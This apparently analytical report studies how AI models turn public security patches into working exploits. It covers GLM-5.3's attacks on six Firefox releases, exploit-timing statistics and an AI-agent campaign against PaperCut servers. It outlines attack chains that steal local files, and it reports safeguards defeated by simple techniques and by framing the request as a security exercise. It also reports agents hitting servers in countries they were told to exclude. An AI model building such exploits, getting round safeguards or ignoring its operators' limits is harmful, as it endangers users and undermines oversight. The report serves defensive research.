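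Exploitation skill can also improve quickly. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model it had used for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the new model, reports that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability developed faster than it had expected.

### An open-weight model against current Firefox releases

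In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived." They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which would place it slightly below Mythos Preview.

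*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, the model got the browser, some simple tools and only the information that was public on release day. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the researchers told the model to look for fixes not yet in the release and then gave it no further help.

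The goal was a web page that would read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. This would let the attacker steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a user logged in to websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours. In one attempt, the model used an upcoming fix for a memory bug to gain control over memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reading the file. The model diagnosed crashes, gave up on approaches that failed and added stages until the page worked.

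Six successes in six releases is strong evidence that the attack was feasible, but weaker evidence that it was reliable. If the six tests were independent, a true success rate as low as 61% would produce six successes one time in 20. The tests weren't fully independent, because consecutive releases share most of their code and three of the six were small updates to the previous release.

A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research as a whole, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker could skip some of this work by testing against an ordinary copy of Firefox. But the researchers may have learned how to set the model up from the preliminary tests, and a newcomer would have to pay to learn the same things.

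$100,000 spread over six releases is about $17,000 per release. An attacker who spent $1,000 on each weekly release for a year would average under $3,000 per release, including the initial research. The $1,000 figure therefore fits a persistent attacker better than someone who wants to attack Firefox once.

### How much searching the patches saved

Anthropic's models started with the right patch, while GLM-5.3 had to pick out silent fixes from Mozilla's public code changes. GLM-5.3's success may seem surprising, because the detection tools that Loose and colleagues trained missed at least 80% of security fixes at a low false-alarm rate.

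But an attacker needs to recognise only one usable fix. If a release leaves n usable fixes open, and the attacker recognises each with probability q, the chance of recognising at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.2 and n = 10, this is 89%. Ten is a made-up number but a plausible one, since 15 of the 18 patches in Anthropic's test went into a single Firefox release. An attacker who misses most individual fixes can therefore still have a high chance of finding a way in.

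The patches did not supply everything, however. Ament and colleagues report that every attack on the most recent Firefox versions combined a publicly fixed bug with a separate bug that nobody had published. The public fix gave GLM-5.3 some control inside the browser, and the unpublished bug got it past the protections around the user's files. (*GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report, has the model using the unpublished bug against all six releases, but Epoch AI's own summary is more limited.)

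For those versions, an attacker with the patch no longer had to search for a way into the browser, but still had to find a way out of it to the user's files. CTF exploitation tasks don't measure skill at finding that way out.

The second search turned out to be much easier than assumed in the earlier example of a chain with one unknown bug, where the chance of finding and exploiting that bug was 0.7%. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 found the same unpublished bug in every attempt, so its real chance with this bug was close to 1. The search also started with a known protection to get past, which probably narrowed it.

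That result may not hold for later versions of Firefox. Epoch AI reported the bug to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, and the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. A test on 159.0 or later would show how much the earlier successes depended on one easily found flaw.

The fix makes the attack easier against anyone still running version 158. Both kinds of bug in the chain now have public patches, so an attacker can read about the second one instead of discovering it. The attack needed a zero-day in mid-October, but it now needs only n-days against a user who has not updated since.

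### Differences between the two studies

| | Xiao and colleagues | Ament and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 18 Firefox and 21 Windows patches from early 2026, assigned one at a time | Any public fix not yet in the release, chosen by the model |
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, and the Windows kernel | The whole Firefox browser |
| Goal | Run code outside the engine's limits, or take full control of Windows | Read a visitor's file and send it to the attacker |
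| Limit per attempt | Three million tokens (Firefox) | 48 hours |
| Cost of a success | About $2,000 (Windows) | About $1,000 |
| Safeguards | Off | None triggered |
| Testers | The models' developer | An outside group |

GLM-5.3 broke into a whole browser six times out of six, while Mythos Preview, probably the stronger model, exploited only 44% of patches in the JavaScript engine. The main reason for the difference is likely that GLM-5.3 could choose which bugs to exploit. Anthropic counted how many assigned bugs a model could exploit, while Epoch AI counted how many releases it could compromise by any route.

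Suppose a model can exploit each patched bug with an independent probability of 11%, the rate for Opus 4.8. Given 15 patches, it would exploit at least one bug 83% of the time, and a model with a rate of 44% would almost always succeed. The fourfold difference in rates nearly disappears because extra exploits for the same release add little. Real chances aren't independent, and a complete attack also needs a way past the sandbox. Still, the large gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on any particular bug becomes much smaller when an attacker can use any of them.

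Anthropic's Firefox exploits would be only one stage of a real attack, while Epoch AI tested the complete attack on the software people were using at the time. Epoch AI's results are therefore closer to real harm, although its researchers did not have to lure victims to the page or avoid detection.

Using current releases also reduces the risk that the answers were in the model's training data. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, before Mozilla released any of the six versions. Anthropic took the same precaution by choosing Windows bugs from after the models' training cutoff.

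Safeguards affect who could repeat each result. Anthropic switched them off to measure what its models could do, and it offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. An ordinary customer would have had to get past the safeguards, or would have had no access to the model. Epoch AI described its request to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, and no provider of the model, including Z.ai, blocked it.

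Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Stronger safeguards would still offer limited protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs a copy can try to remove them.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to present its models as powerful, and it also runs a programme that gives defenders early access to them. Outsiders could not easily check the results for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI doesn't sell GLM-5.3, and other researchers can download the model and repeat the experiment. The two groups have different interests and used different models and targets, but both found that a working exploit takes hours or at most two days, which makes the finding more credible.

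### Exploits compared with update schedules

| Software | How long protection takes | How long the model took |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | Median of 19 days from public fix to release | Under an hour for the first engine exploit, about 12 hours for all eight |
| Windows with Autopatch | 7 days to reach 90% of devices, forced restart on day 11 | 31 minutes for the first crash, hours for full control |
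| Firefox, September and October 2026 | A new release about every 7 days | 12 to 48 hours for a full attack |

Mozilla published the fix for the first Firefox bug that Mythos Preview exploited 18 days before releasing version 148. An attacker using the same model from the day of publication could have had an exploit for nearly all of that time. With a typical gap of 19 days, even an exploit that took 12 hours to write would have been usable for 18 and a half days before ordinary users could install the fix.

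On Windows, the gap is only the time organisations take to install the fix, because Microsoft releases it to attackers and users on the same day. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, as an example of fairly fast patching. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and it does not force a restart until day 11. The researchers estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device in such a fleet received the update.

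Browser makers have already responded by releasing updates more often. Mozilla moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Google now updates Chrome every week too. Epoch AI ran its experiment after this change, and GLM-5.3 still compromised all six Firefox releases that were current during the 40 days studied. Each release was current for just under seven days on average.

If the attacker starts on release day and needs 12 to 48 hours, the exploit is ready about five or six days before the next release. It may work for longer, because some public fixes go into a beta version first and may miss the next release. Ament and colleagues recommend shortening that wait. Once the update is released, it doesn't protect users until they restart the browser.

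To beat a 12-hour exploit by speed alone, Mozilla would have to test a fix, ship it and get it installed within 12 hours of publishing it. That seems unrealistic for most software. Ament and colleagues therefore also recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. This would make Firefox more like Windows, where g starts on the day the update becomes available. There would still be a delay before users installed the update, and Anthropic's Windows results suggest that shipping only compiled files gives limited protection against a strong model.

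Epoch AI also recommends that developers publish fixes at different times if an attacker could chain the bugs together. The attacker would then have to find part of the chain unaided, whereas fixes published together may reveal the complete attack. The extra bug in the Firefox attacks shows that this can slow an attacker down without stopping one.

Browsers are among the easiest products to update. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI's researchers worry more about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months to reach users. Xiao and colleagues have similar concerns about medical devices and industrial equipment, whose owners may be able to install patches only during fixed maintenance periods. For these systems, cutting t, the time from published patch to working exploit, from a month to a day could give attackers several weeks to use an exploit when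 they would otherwise have had none.

Xiao and colleagues think having fewer bugs to patch is a more lasting solution than patching faster. They suggest rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and adding protections that make whole classes of exploit impossible. These changes would also help against unknown bugs, but replacing old code takes far longer than changing a release schedule.

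### Chrome and newer models

Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, without success. The researchers caution that this is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They suggest Kimi K3.1 Pro might be such a model, based on its developer's early benchmark results.

Researchers have since used stronger AI systems to break into Chrome. In October 2026, the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to help build a chain of three bugs that ran code on Windows in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). This AI-assisted work is not directly comparable with GLM-5.3's unaided attempts, but it suggests that Epoch AI's failure was due more to the model and the set-up than to an absolute limit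 on what AI can do against Chrome.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attack chains that an unreleased research model had built. One gave the attacker control of code in Chrome after a single click, and another worked on Linux without any action by the user. The others affected Safari, Android and Windows. These attacks used newly discovered bugs, so they don't measure how much time a patch saves an attacker. They show that some models no longer need a patch to attack well-defended software, so delaying the publication of fixes is less useful against anyone with access to such a model.

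Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Anthropic's timed tests with a newer model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 does not include one, but it shows that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the company's other two hacking tests, one of which uses Firefox 147. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and that it is better at finding vulnerabilities. The best models at the end of 2026 would therefore probably exceed the 44% and 38% that Mythos Preview achieved, and would probably take less time.

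## Statistics on how soon vulnerabilities are exploited

Laboratory tests show how quickly a model can turn a patch into an exploit, but not how quickly attackers do so in practice. Several security companies publish figures on real attacks. The best known comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose average time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days in 2025. The negative figure means that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. This average is a very poor measure of how long attackers need once they have a patch, so it does not rule out AI making them faster.

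### Six averages from Mandiant

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020 and early 2021 (SoS-VO, *Time-To-Exploit*), then to 32 in 2021–22 and 5 in 2023 (SC Media, *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*). It was −1 day in 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). Mandiant's announcement in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of −7 days for 2025.

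The figures for 2021–22 (32 days) and 2023 (5 days) must also be means. Zero-days made up 62% of the bugs in the 2021–22 edition and 70% in the 2023 edition, according to Breaker Rolfe (2024), in *Google Mandiant*. When more than half the bugs are zero-days, the median can't be above zero.

These averages include zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes the 2023 figure as the time to exploit "before or after a patch is released". The 2024 and 2025 averages could not be negative without zero-days.

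The basis of the 63-day average for 2018–19 is less clear. In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) analysed 60 vulnerabilities from that period for Mandiant. Attackers exploited 58% of them before a patch was available and 42% afterwards. The post gives no average, so we can't use it to confirm that the 63-day figure includes zero-days or comes from these 60 vulnerabilities.

This is almost certainly the analysis that Xiao and colleagues cited for their claim that 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to be exploited. But the post's percentages imply that attackers exploited about 16 within a month and about nine later. Of the 60 bugs, they exploited 12% in the first week after the patch and another 15% in the rest of the first month. Human attackers were therefore faster than Xiao and colleagues' comparison suggests, although still much slower than the models in the timed tests.

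### An average of two different things

For a zero-day, the time to exploit is how long attackers used the bug before a patch came out, which depends on how well they hid and how fast the maintainers reacted. For an n-day, it is how long attackers took to exploit the bug after the patch came out, and only this figure is relevant to patch diffing.

Let s be the share of zero-days, Z their average time (a negative number) and N the average time for n-days. The overall average is

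T = s·Z + (1 − s)·N.

T can fall because s rises, even if N stays the same. In this invented example, attackers exploit ten bugs each year.

| | Zero-days | N-days | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5, at −20 days | 5, at 40 days | 10 days |
| Second year | 8, at −20 days | 2, at 40 days | −8 days |
| Third year | 8, at −20 days | 2, at 60 days | −4 days |

The average time to exploit falls by 18 days from the first year to the second, even though attackers don't exploit any n-day faster. Compared with the first year, attackers in the third year take 20 days longer to exploit each n-day, but the average is still 14 days lower.

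The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when most of the bugs were n-days. If attackers exploit nine n-days, each ten days after its patch, and one zero-day 160 days before its patch, the average is (90 − 160) / 10, or −7 days.

A rough check with Mandiant's figures shows that the larger share of zero-days can't explain the whole fall in T. If the averages for zero-days (Z) and n-days (N) had stayed the same between 2021–22 and 2023, the rise in s from 62% to 70% would have lowered T by 0.08 × (N − Z). That would account for the full 27-day fall only if N − Z were about 338 days, which, given the 32-day average in 2021–22, would put N at about eight months. But only two of the 41 n-days from 2023 took longer than six months, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, so N can't have been that high. Mandiant itself attributed the fall to both more zero-days relative to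 n-days and faster exploitation of n-days.

The fall from 5 days to −7 is harder to explain. Google Cloud reports 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so a rise in their number can't be the reason. Zero-days may still have become a larger share of exploited bugs, or attackers may have used them for longer before a patch appeared. Kutscher describes espionage groups that stayed in victims' networks for nearly 400 days. If one such group had used a zero-day for 400 days before the patch, that bug alone would lower the average for 130 bugs by about three days.

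### Which bugs enter the count

Mandiant also seems to have changed which bugs it counts. Metrick and colleagues included any bug that attackers exploited during the study period, however old it was. Two of these bugs had catalogue numbers from 2010 and 2012, and Mandiant first saw attackers use them in 2019. One bug exploited nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to the mean of a 60-bug sample. If the 63-day average included such cases, one or two bugs could account for most of it.

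*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, explains that the 2023 edition covers only bugs disclosed in 2023. Mandiant published its analysis in October 2024, so no n-day in it could have taken longer than about 22 months to be exploited. Some of the fall in time-to-exploit from 63 days to 5 may therefore reflect the inclusion rules rather than faster attackers.

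All these averages leave out the great majority of vulnerabilities, because nobody has seen attackers exploit them. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of bugs with evidence of exploitation. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the number of bugs added to the list in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the vulnerabilities published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Roughly 99 patches in 100 may therefore fix bugs that never have a recorded attack, so an average of −7 days doesn't mean that patches will usually come too late.

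The dates of the recorded attacks are also uncertain. Companies often don't disclose when exploitation began, or give only the month or quarter. Late detection makes attackers look slower than they were, and can make a zero-day look like an n-day. If attackers start ten days before the patch and nobody notices until 20 days after the patch, the bug is recorded as an n-day that took 20 days to exploit.

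Better detection can also make attackers seem to speed up when they haven't. VulnCheck added 495 bugs to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and 79 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one of them. VulnCheck's own decoy machines detected attacks on 61 of the 495, and CISA's official list included only 12 of those 61. A company with fewer decoys would have recorded some of these attacks later or missed them.

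### Where the clock starts

The time to exploit also depends on which event it is measured from. Copy Fail, the Linux bug described earlier, was on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by 1 May 2026. That was 30 days after the fix became public, nine days after the bug received its catalogue number, two days after the announcement, and one day after the first distributions shipped patches. Someone studying patch diffing would want to measure from the public fix, but most datasets don't record when the fix appeared in the source code.

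Accounts of Mandiant's series differ on whether it measures time to exploitation from the patch or from public disclosure. In the sample that Metrick and colleagues studied, the patch came about nine days after disclosure on average. Measuring from the patch instead of disclosure would therefore lower the average by about nine days, more than the whole change from 2024 to 2025.

| Dataset | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
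|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known exploitation | Mean of −1 day in 2024 and −7 in 2025 |
| VulnCheck | Publication in the catalogue | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in early 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median of 8.5 days in 2024 and 5.0 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Mean of 61.0 days in 2024 and 28.5 in 2025 |

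The security company Rapid7 (2026) reports a mean for 2025 that is almost six times its median, because a few bugs took very long. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports another average, the time from disclosure to observed exploitation, which fell from 745 days to 44 in about five years. All these measures are falling, but their current values range from minus seven days to nearly three months.

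VulnCheck found that 28.93% of the bugs on its 2025 list had evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published in the catalogue. Some of these may not have been zero-day attacks, because the fix is often public more than two weeks before the announcement and attackers may have started from it. An attacker who spotted a silent fix through patch diffing and exploited the bug two weeks later would often be counted in VulnCheck's 29%.

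### The Zero Day Clock

The Zero Day Clock, a website by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, has the most dramatic numbers. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*, it showed a median time from disclosure to exploitation of 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. By 23 July 2026 it showed a mean of −8 hours, compared with 21.5 days for 2025, and a zero-day rate above 80%. Geenens (2026), who works for the security vendor Radware, concludes in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that defenders no longer have any time between disclosure and attack.

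An early description of the method by Zero Day Clock explains some of these results. The clock starts when the bug appears in the US government's National Vulnerability Database and stops at the earliest date in any of several exploit sources. These included the creation date of a code repository containing a proof of concept, which need not be an exploit. For medians, the site set every negative time to zero. It then fitted an exponential curve to the yearly medians,

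TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018)),

where a is the fitted value for 2018 and b sets how fast it falls. Such a curve always predicts a further fall towards zero, even if the early values were high only because of poor data.

Jericho (2026) argues in *Zero Day Clock* that they were. In 2018 hardly anyone kept lists of exploited vulnerabilities, so researchers had to match old attacks to catalogue entries long afterwards. By March 2026 the site had excluded proofs of concept from the calculation, but it still gave two definitions: the time until confirmed exploitation and the time until an exploit became available.

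Another problem is that the database's publication date can be later than a bug's first disclosure. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* finds that bugs disclosed in 2024 and 2025 reached the database an average of 15.2 days after first disclosure. If attackers exploit a bug ten days after disclosure and the database lists it five days later, the site calculates a time to exploit of −5 days and labels the bug a zero-day.

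This may be why the site's zero-day counts are so high. Jericho reports that the site showed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB, a commercial database, had 89. Jericho works on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison, but Google's count for that year, 78, is much closer to VulnDB's.

Such a chart also tends to understate the time to exploitation for the latest year. July 2026 figures could include a bug disclosed in June and exploited the same day, but not one disclosed in June and exploited in September. If the site groups bugs by year of disclosure, its 2026 average will rise as slower attacks are recorded. VulnCheck's list, one of the site's sources, includes every bug with new evidence of exploitation, whatever its age. In the first half of 2026, 30% of the additions were bugs published more than a year earlier, and only 23% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day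 of publication.

### Faster exploitation of n-days in 2026

Attackers seem to have sped up after disclosure, judging by VulnCheck's figures. The share of bugs exploited on or before publication fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. That alone should have raised the median time from publication to exploitation, but the median fell from 120 days to 80. A larger share of bugs must therefore have been exploited in the first 80 days after publication.

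This may be partly because attackers had more new bugs to choose from. VulnCheck reports 45% more published vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones. When the number of new bugs rises sharply, the typical exploited bug will be younger even if attackers need as long as before to exploit any particular one.

Another of VulnCheck's measures avoids this problem by following each group of bugs for the same length of time. About 200 of the vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of bugs exploited early has therefore hardly grown, and their share of all new bugs has fallen. But the total could have stayed about the same even if exploitation had shifted from zero-days to fast n-days.

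Google's figures suggest such a shift. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026 (about 18 a month), compared with 127 in all of 2025 (about 11 a month).

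Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves roughly 31 n-days in 2025 and 53 in the first eight months of 2026, so n-days rose from under three a month to between six and seven. The zero-day share would have fallen from about 75% to 62%. These are estimates from rounded averages, but they agree with Google's conclusion that n-days account for most of the growth.

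Mandiant's average is also misleading when it rises. If the 2026 average follows the same mix, it could rise, and attackers would appear to have slowed down in a year when they exploited more than twice as many n-days a month.

Google observed exploitation of only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, compared with VulnCheck's 1.4%. VulnCheck's figure is higher partly because it includes older bugs. VulnCheck also covers many flaws in add-ons for website software, and website software accounted for a third of the bugs it added. Google's figure will probably rise, because attackers had at most a few weeks to exploit the bugs disclosed in August.

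### How much of the change AI explains

Most of the fall in Mandiant's average time to exploit came too early for AI agents to have caused it. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. GPT-4's early success at exploiting known vulnerabilities came only in 2024.

Other datasets show that exploitation was already very fast before AI could have helped much. Rapid7 (2023) examined 50 of the most notable vulnerabilities and attacks of 2022 and found a median time to exploitation of one day. That sample favours fast attacks, because a bug often becomes notable when many attackers use it at once. For vulnerabilities from late 2017, Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker's First-Mover Advantage* found a median of 5.5 days until an exploit was available. Attackers also benefited from other people's work. Metrick and colleagues list nine cases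 from 2018 and 2019 in which exploitation apparently began within two days of someone publishing a proof of concept or exploit.

Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and that most successful intrusions still come from basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant did see attackers use AI, for instance in malware that queried a language model while running, but this has little to do with how quickly they turned patches into exploits.

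Verizon went further when it announced its 2026 breach report, saying that AI was shrinking defenders' window from months to hours, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. But Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) notes that the report's data cover only November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that this was before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. The data show that more breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, but slower patching could also explain the increase.

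The growth in n-day exploitation during 2026 is more plausibly an effect of AI, since it came after models had become much more capable and involved the kind of bug for which a patch helps attackers most. Google's researchers say only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI to analyse patches and announcements than to look for new zero-days (Greig 2026, *Google*). The number of vulnerabilities exploited per month rose by about two thirds, but this could also be because the increase in disclosures gave attackers far more vulnerabilities to choose from.

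A better statistic would exclude zero-days and report the share of patched bugs that attackers exploit within 30 days of the fix becoming public. Separate figures for bugs with and without a public exploit would be even more useful. If attackers use AI to work out exploits from patches, early exploitation should increase most among bugs with no public exploit to copy.

### How long organisations take to patch

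A faster exploit does more harm if its targets are slow to install the fix. Verizon's report found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a bug on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32 days a year earlier. CyberScoop, which quotes the figure from the report, says more than 13,000 organisations were studied. Organisations have good reason to patch the listed bugs first, so other bugs may take longer.

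Only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities were fully patched, down from 38%. The median organisation faced 16 such vulnerabilities, up from 11. Exploited vulnerabilities were the starting point for 31% of breaches, and became the most common way in for the first time in Verizon's series. Mandiant's figure for 2025 is almost the same, at 32% of intrusions, but exploits had already been the most common way in for six years in its data.

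The median of 43 days is hard to reconcile with only 26% of cases being fully patched. If organisations patched half of the remaining cases every 43 days, about 95% would be patched after six months. The median may cover only the cases that organisations finished. "Fully patched" is also a strict standard, because one missed server leaves a case open. According to CISO Platform, Verizon's report includes an analysis of more than a billion records that tracks how the unpatched share changes over time. That curve would be a better basis for estimating exposure than a single median.

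### What a faster exploit does to exposure

As a simplifying assumption, suppose that the share of unpatched systems halves every h days after the patch becomes available. The share still unpatched on day t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The table compares an exploit that is ready after 30 days with one ready after half a day, about the time achieved in the faster laboratory tests. The first row uses Verizon's 43 days as the halving time, although Verizon did not measure it as one. The second row describes a group of organisations that patch very quickly.

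| Unpatched share halves every | Unpatched on day 30 | Unpatched after half a day |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 62% | 99% |
| 3 days | 0.1% | 89% |

The faster exploit raises the share of vulnerable systems from 62% to 99% in the slow group, and from 0.1% to almost 90% in the fast group. Organisations that patch quickly therefore lose most of the protection they had when an exploit took a month.

This comparison suits an attacker who strikes everywhere as soon as the exploit is ready. If attacks continue for months, it makes more sense to ask how long the average system remains exposed after the exploit exists. Adding up the unpatched share from day t onwards gives

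D(t) = (h / ln 2) · 2^(−t/h).

In the slow group, the average exposure rises from 38 days to 62. In the fast group, it rises from about six minutes to 3.9 days, a smaller increase in days but a much larger one in proportion. Fast patching is still well worth the effort, since it leaves systems exposed for only a sixteenth as long as slow patching does.

The curve probably underestimates how many systems are unpatched, both on the first day and after a year or more. Many organisations test a patch before installing it anywhere, so hardly any systems are patched on the first day, and nearly all may still be unpatched when a one-day exploit appears. With a 43-day halving time, the curve leaves only 0.3% of systems unpatched after a year. But 11% of the exploited bugs that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 had been public for more than four years, which suggests that attackers still find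 enough unpatched systems to make an attack worthwhile. A slower exploit doesn't protect these systems, because their owners may never install the patch.

CISA now recommends patching some vulnerabilities within three days, depending on factors such as evidence of exploitation and exposure to the internet. If an exploit were ready after half a day, an organisation that took the full three days would be vulnerable to it for two and a half days. If the organisation started the three days only when it saw evidence of exploitation, the first attacks would already have happened.

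## Reports of attackers using AI on disclosed bugs

In 2026, several attackers left servers holding their tools and notes open to the internet. From these files, investigators learned some of what the attackers knew about a bug beforehand and which work they gave to AI. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities can't show whether AI helped, because they don't record how attackers wrote their exploits.

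### PaperCut

PaperCut is print-management software with many customers in education. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two previously unknown flaws in it that together let an outsider run code on the server. SC Media reports that its maker issued emergency patches on 27 August. Security researchers, including some at Huntress, used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the disclosure, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

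A much larger attack began on 31 August, four days after the patches. The security company GreyNoise, which watches for attacks with decoy systems around the world, describes it in *Agents Gone Wild*. The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, started with an empty workspace and practised on a copy of PaperCut in a private test network. Just under four hours after starting, they ran code on a real victim's server. Two hours later, they had administrator rights over a victim's whole network. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

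This attacker had the patches and knew from earlier attacks that the bugs were exploitable. The remaining work was much like a CTF exploitation task.

The four hours may have mattered less than they seem to. If the unpatched share of servers halved every 43 days, as in the slow group described earlier, 94% were still vulnerable when the attacker started and 84% would have been a week later. An attacker who spent an extra week writing the exploit would have lost only about a tenth of the targets. If the share halved every three days, it would have fallen from 40% to 8% over that week, and the attacker would have lost four fifths of the targets. Nobody has published the real patching curve for PaperCut, but the hundreds of victims suggest that many owners were slow to patch.

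Most exploitation statistics would also misclassify this campaign. PaperCut's flaws count as zero-days with a negative time to exploit because other attackers exploited them before the patch. But the attacker who compromised these 440 servers started after the patch was public.

### How much of the PaperCut campaign was the AI's work

Accounts differ on how the attacker built the exploit. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, writes that the attacker built it and then handed the break-ins to AI agents. According to GreyNoise's own report, the attacker used AI to develop and test the exploits as well as to run them.

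The agents that carried out the break-ins ran in Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise says they did not use OpenAI's models. It does not name the model that helped write the exploits.

A second investigation, by the security company Blackpoint, gives a better idea of how the attacker and the AI divided the work. While responding to an attack on a PaperCut server, Blackpoint traced the activity to the same internet address that GreyNoise was tracking and found an open directory there with the attacker's programs, target lists and progress notes. According to Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the project began with collecting advisories, looking for other people's research and comparing patched and unpatched versions, then moved on to reproducing the flaw in the laboratory.

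Several of the notes read like an assistant's reports on tasks that a "user" had set, and according to one, the user interrupted a long scan, so a person was supervising at least some of the time. Blackpoint concludes that the files are not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation and don't show which model produced each code change.

Not all of the exploit code was new. When the attacker's own method proved unreliable, a ready-made PaperCut exploit was added to the project from Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools. Some of the later break-ins may have depended more on that published exploit than on anything the AI wrote. The AI clearly did some of the work on the exploit but not all of it, and its exact share can't be measured.

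Blackpoint found that an ordinary program, set to handle up to 200 targets at once, did the campaign's repetitive work. Attackers have long had such programs, so the campaign's most quoted figure, 11 organisations compromised in 26 seconds, is a poor measure of what AI contributed. The AI seems to have been more useful when an attack failed, because it could help work out why, change the code and leave notes for the next session.

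A file from 1 September lists 291 failed attacks by cause. In 60 of them, the attacker's code ran on the server, but the next step failed for reasons that varied by victim. Exploit benchmarks leave out these differences between a laboratory and a real network.

The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 servers and gained control of the whole network at 12 organisations. The attacker had not followed up on every victim when GreyNoise last looked, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure how often the AI failed. Some ordinary defences helped, and in at least one case a web firewall stopped the attack.

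GreyNoise named its report after signs that the agents had disobeyed instructions. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised servers in eight of them. Blackpoint's files suggest that the agents may have attacked most of these servers before they were told not to. The attacker kept changing the list during the campaign, and late on told the AI to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers. However, GreyNoise believes the list of countries to avoid dates from earlier campaigns, in which case the agents did ignore it.

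### A framework that watches for patches

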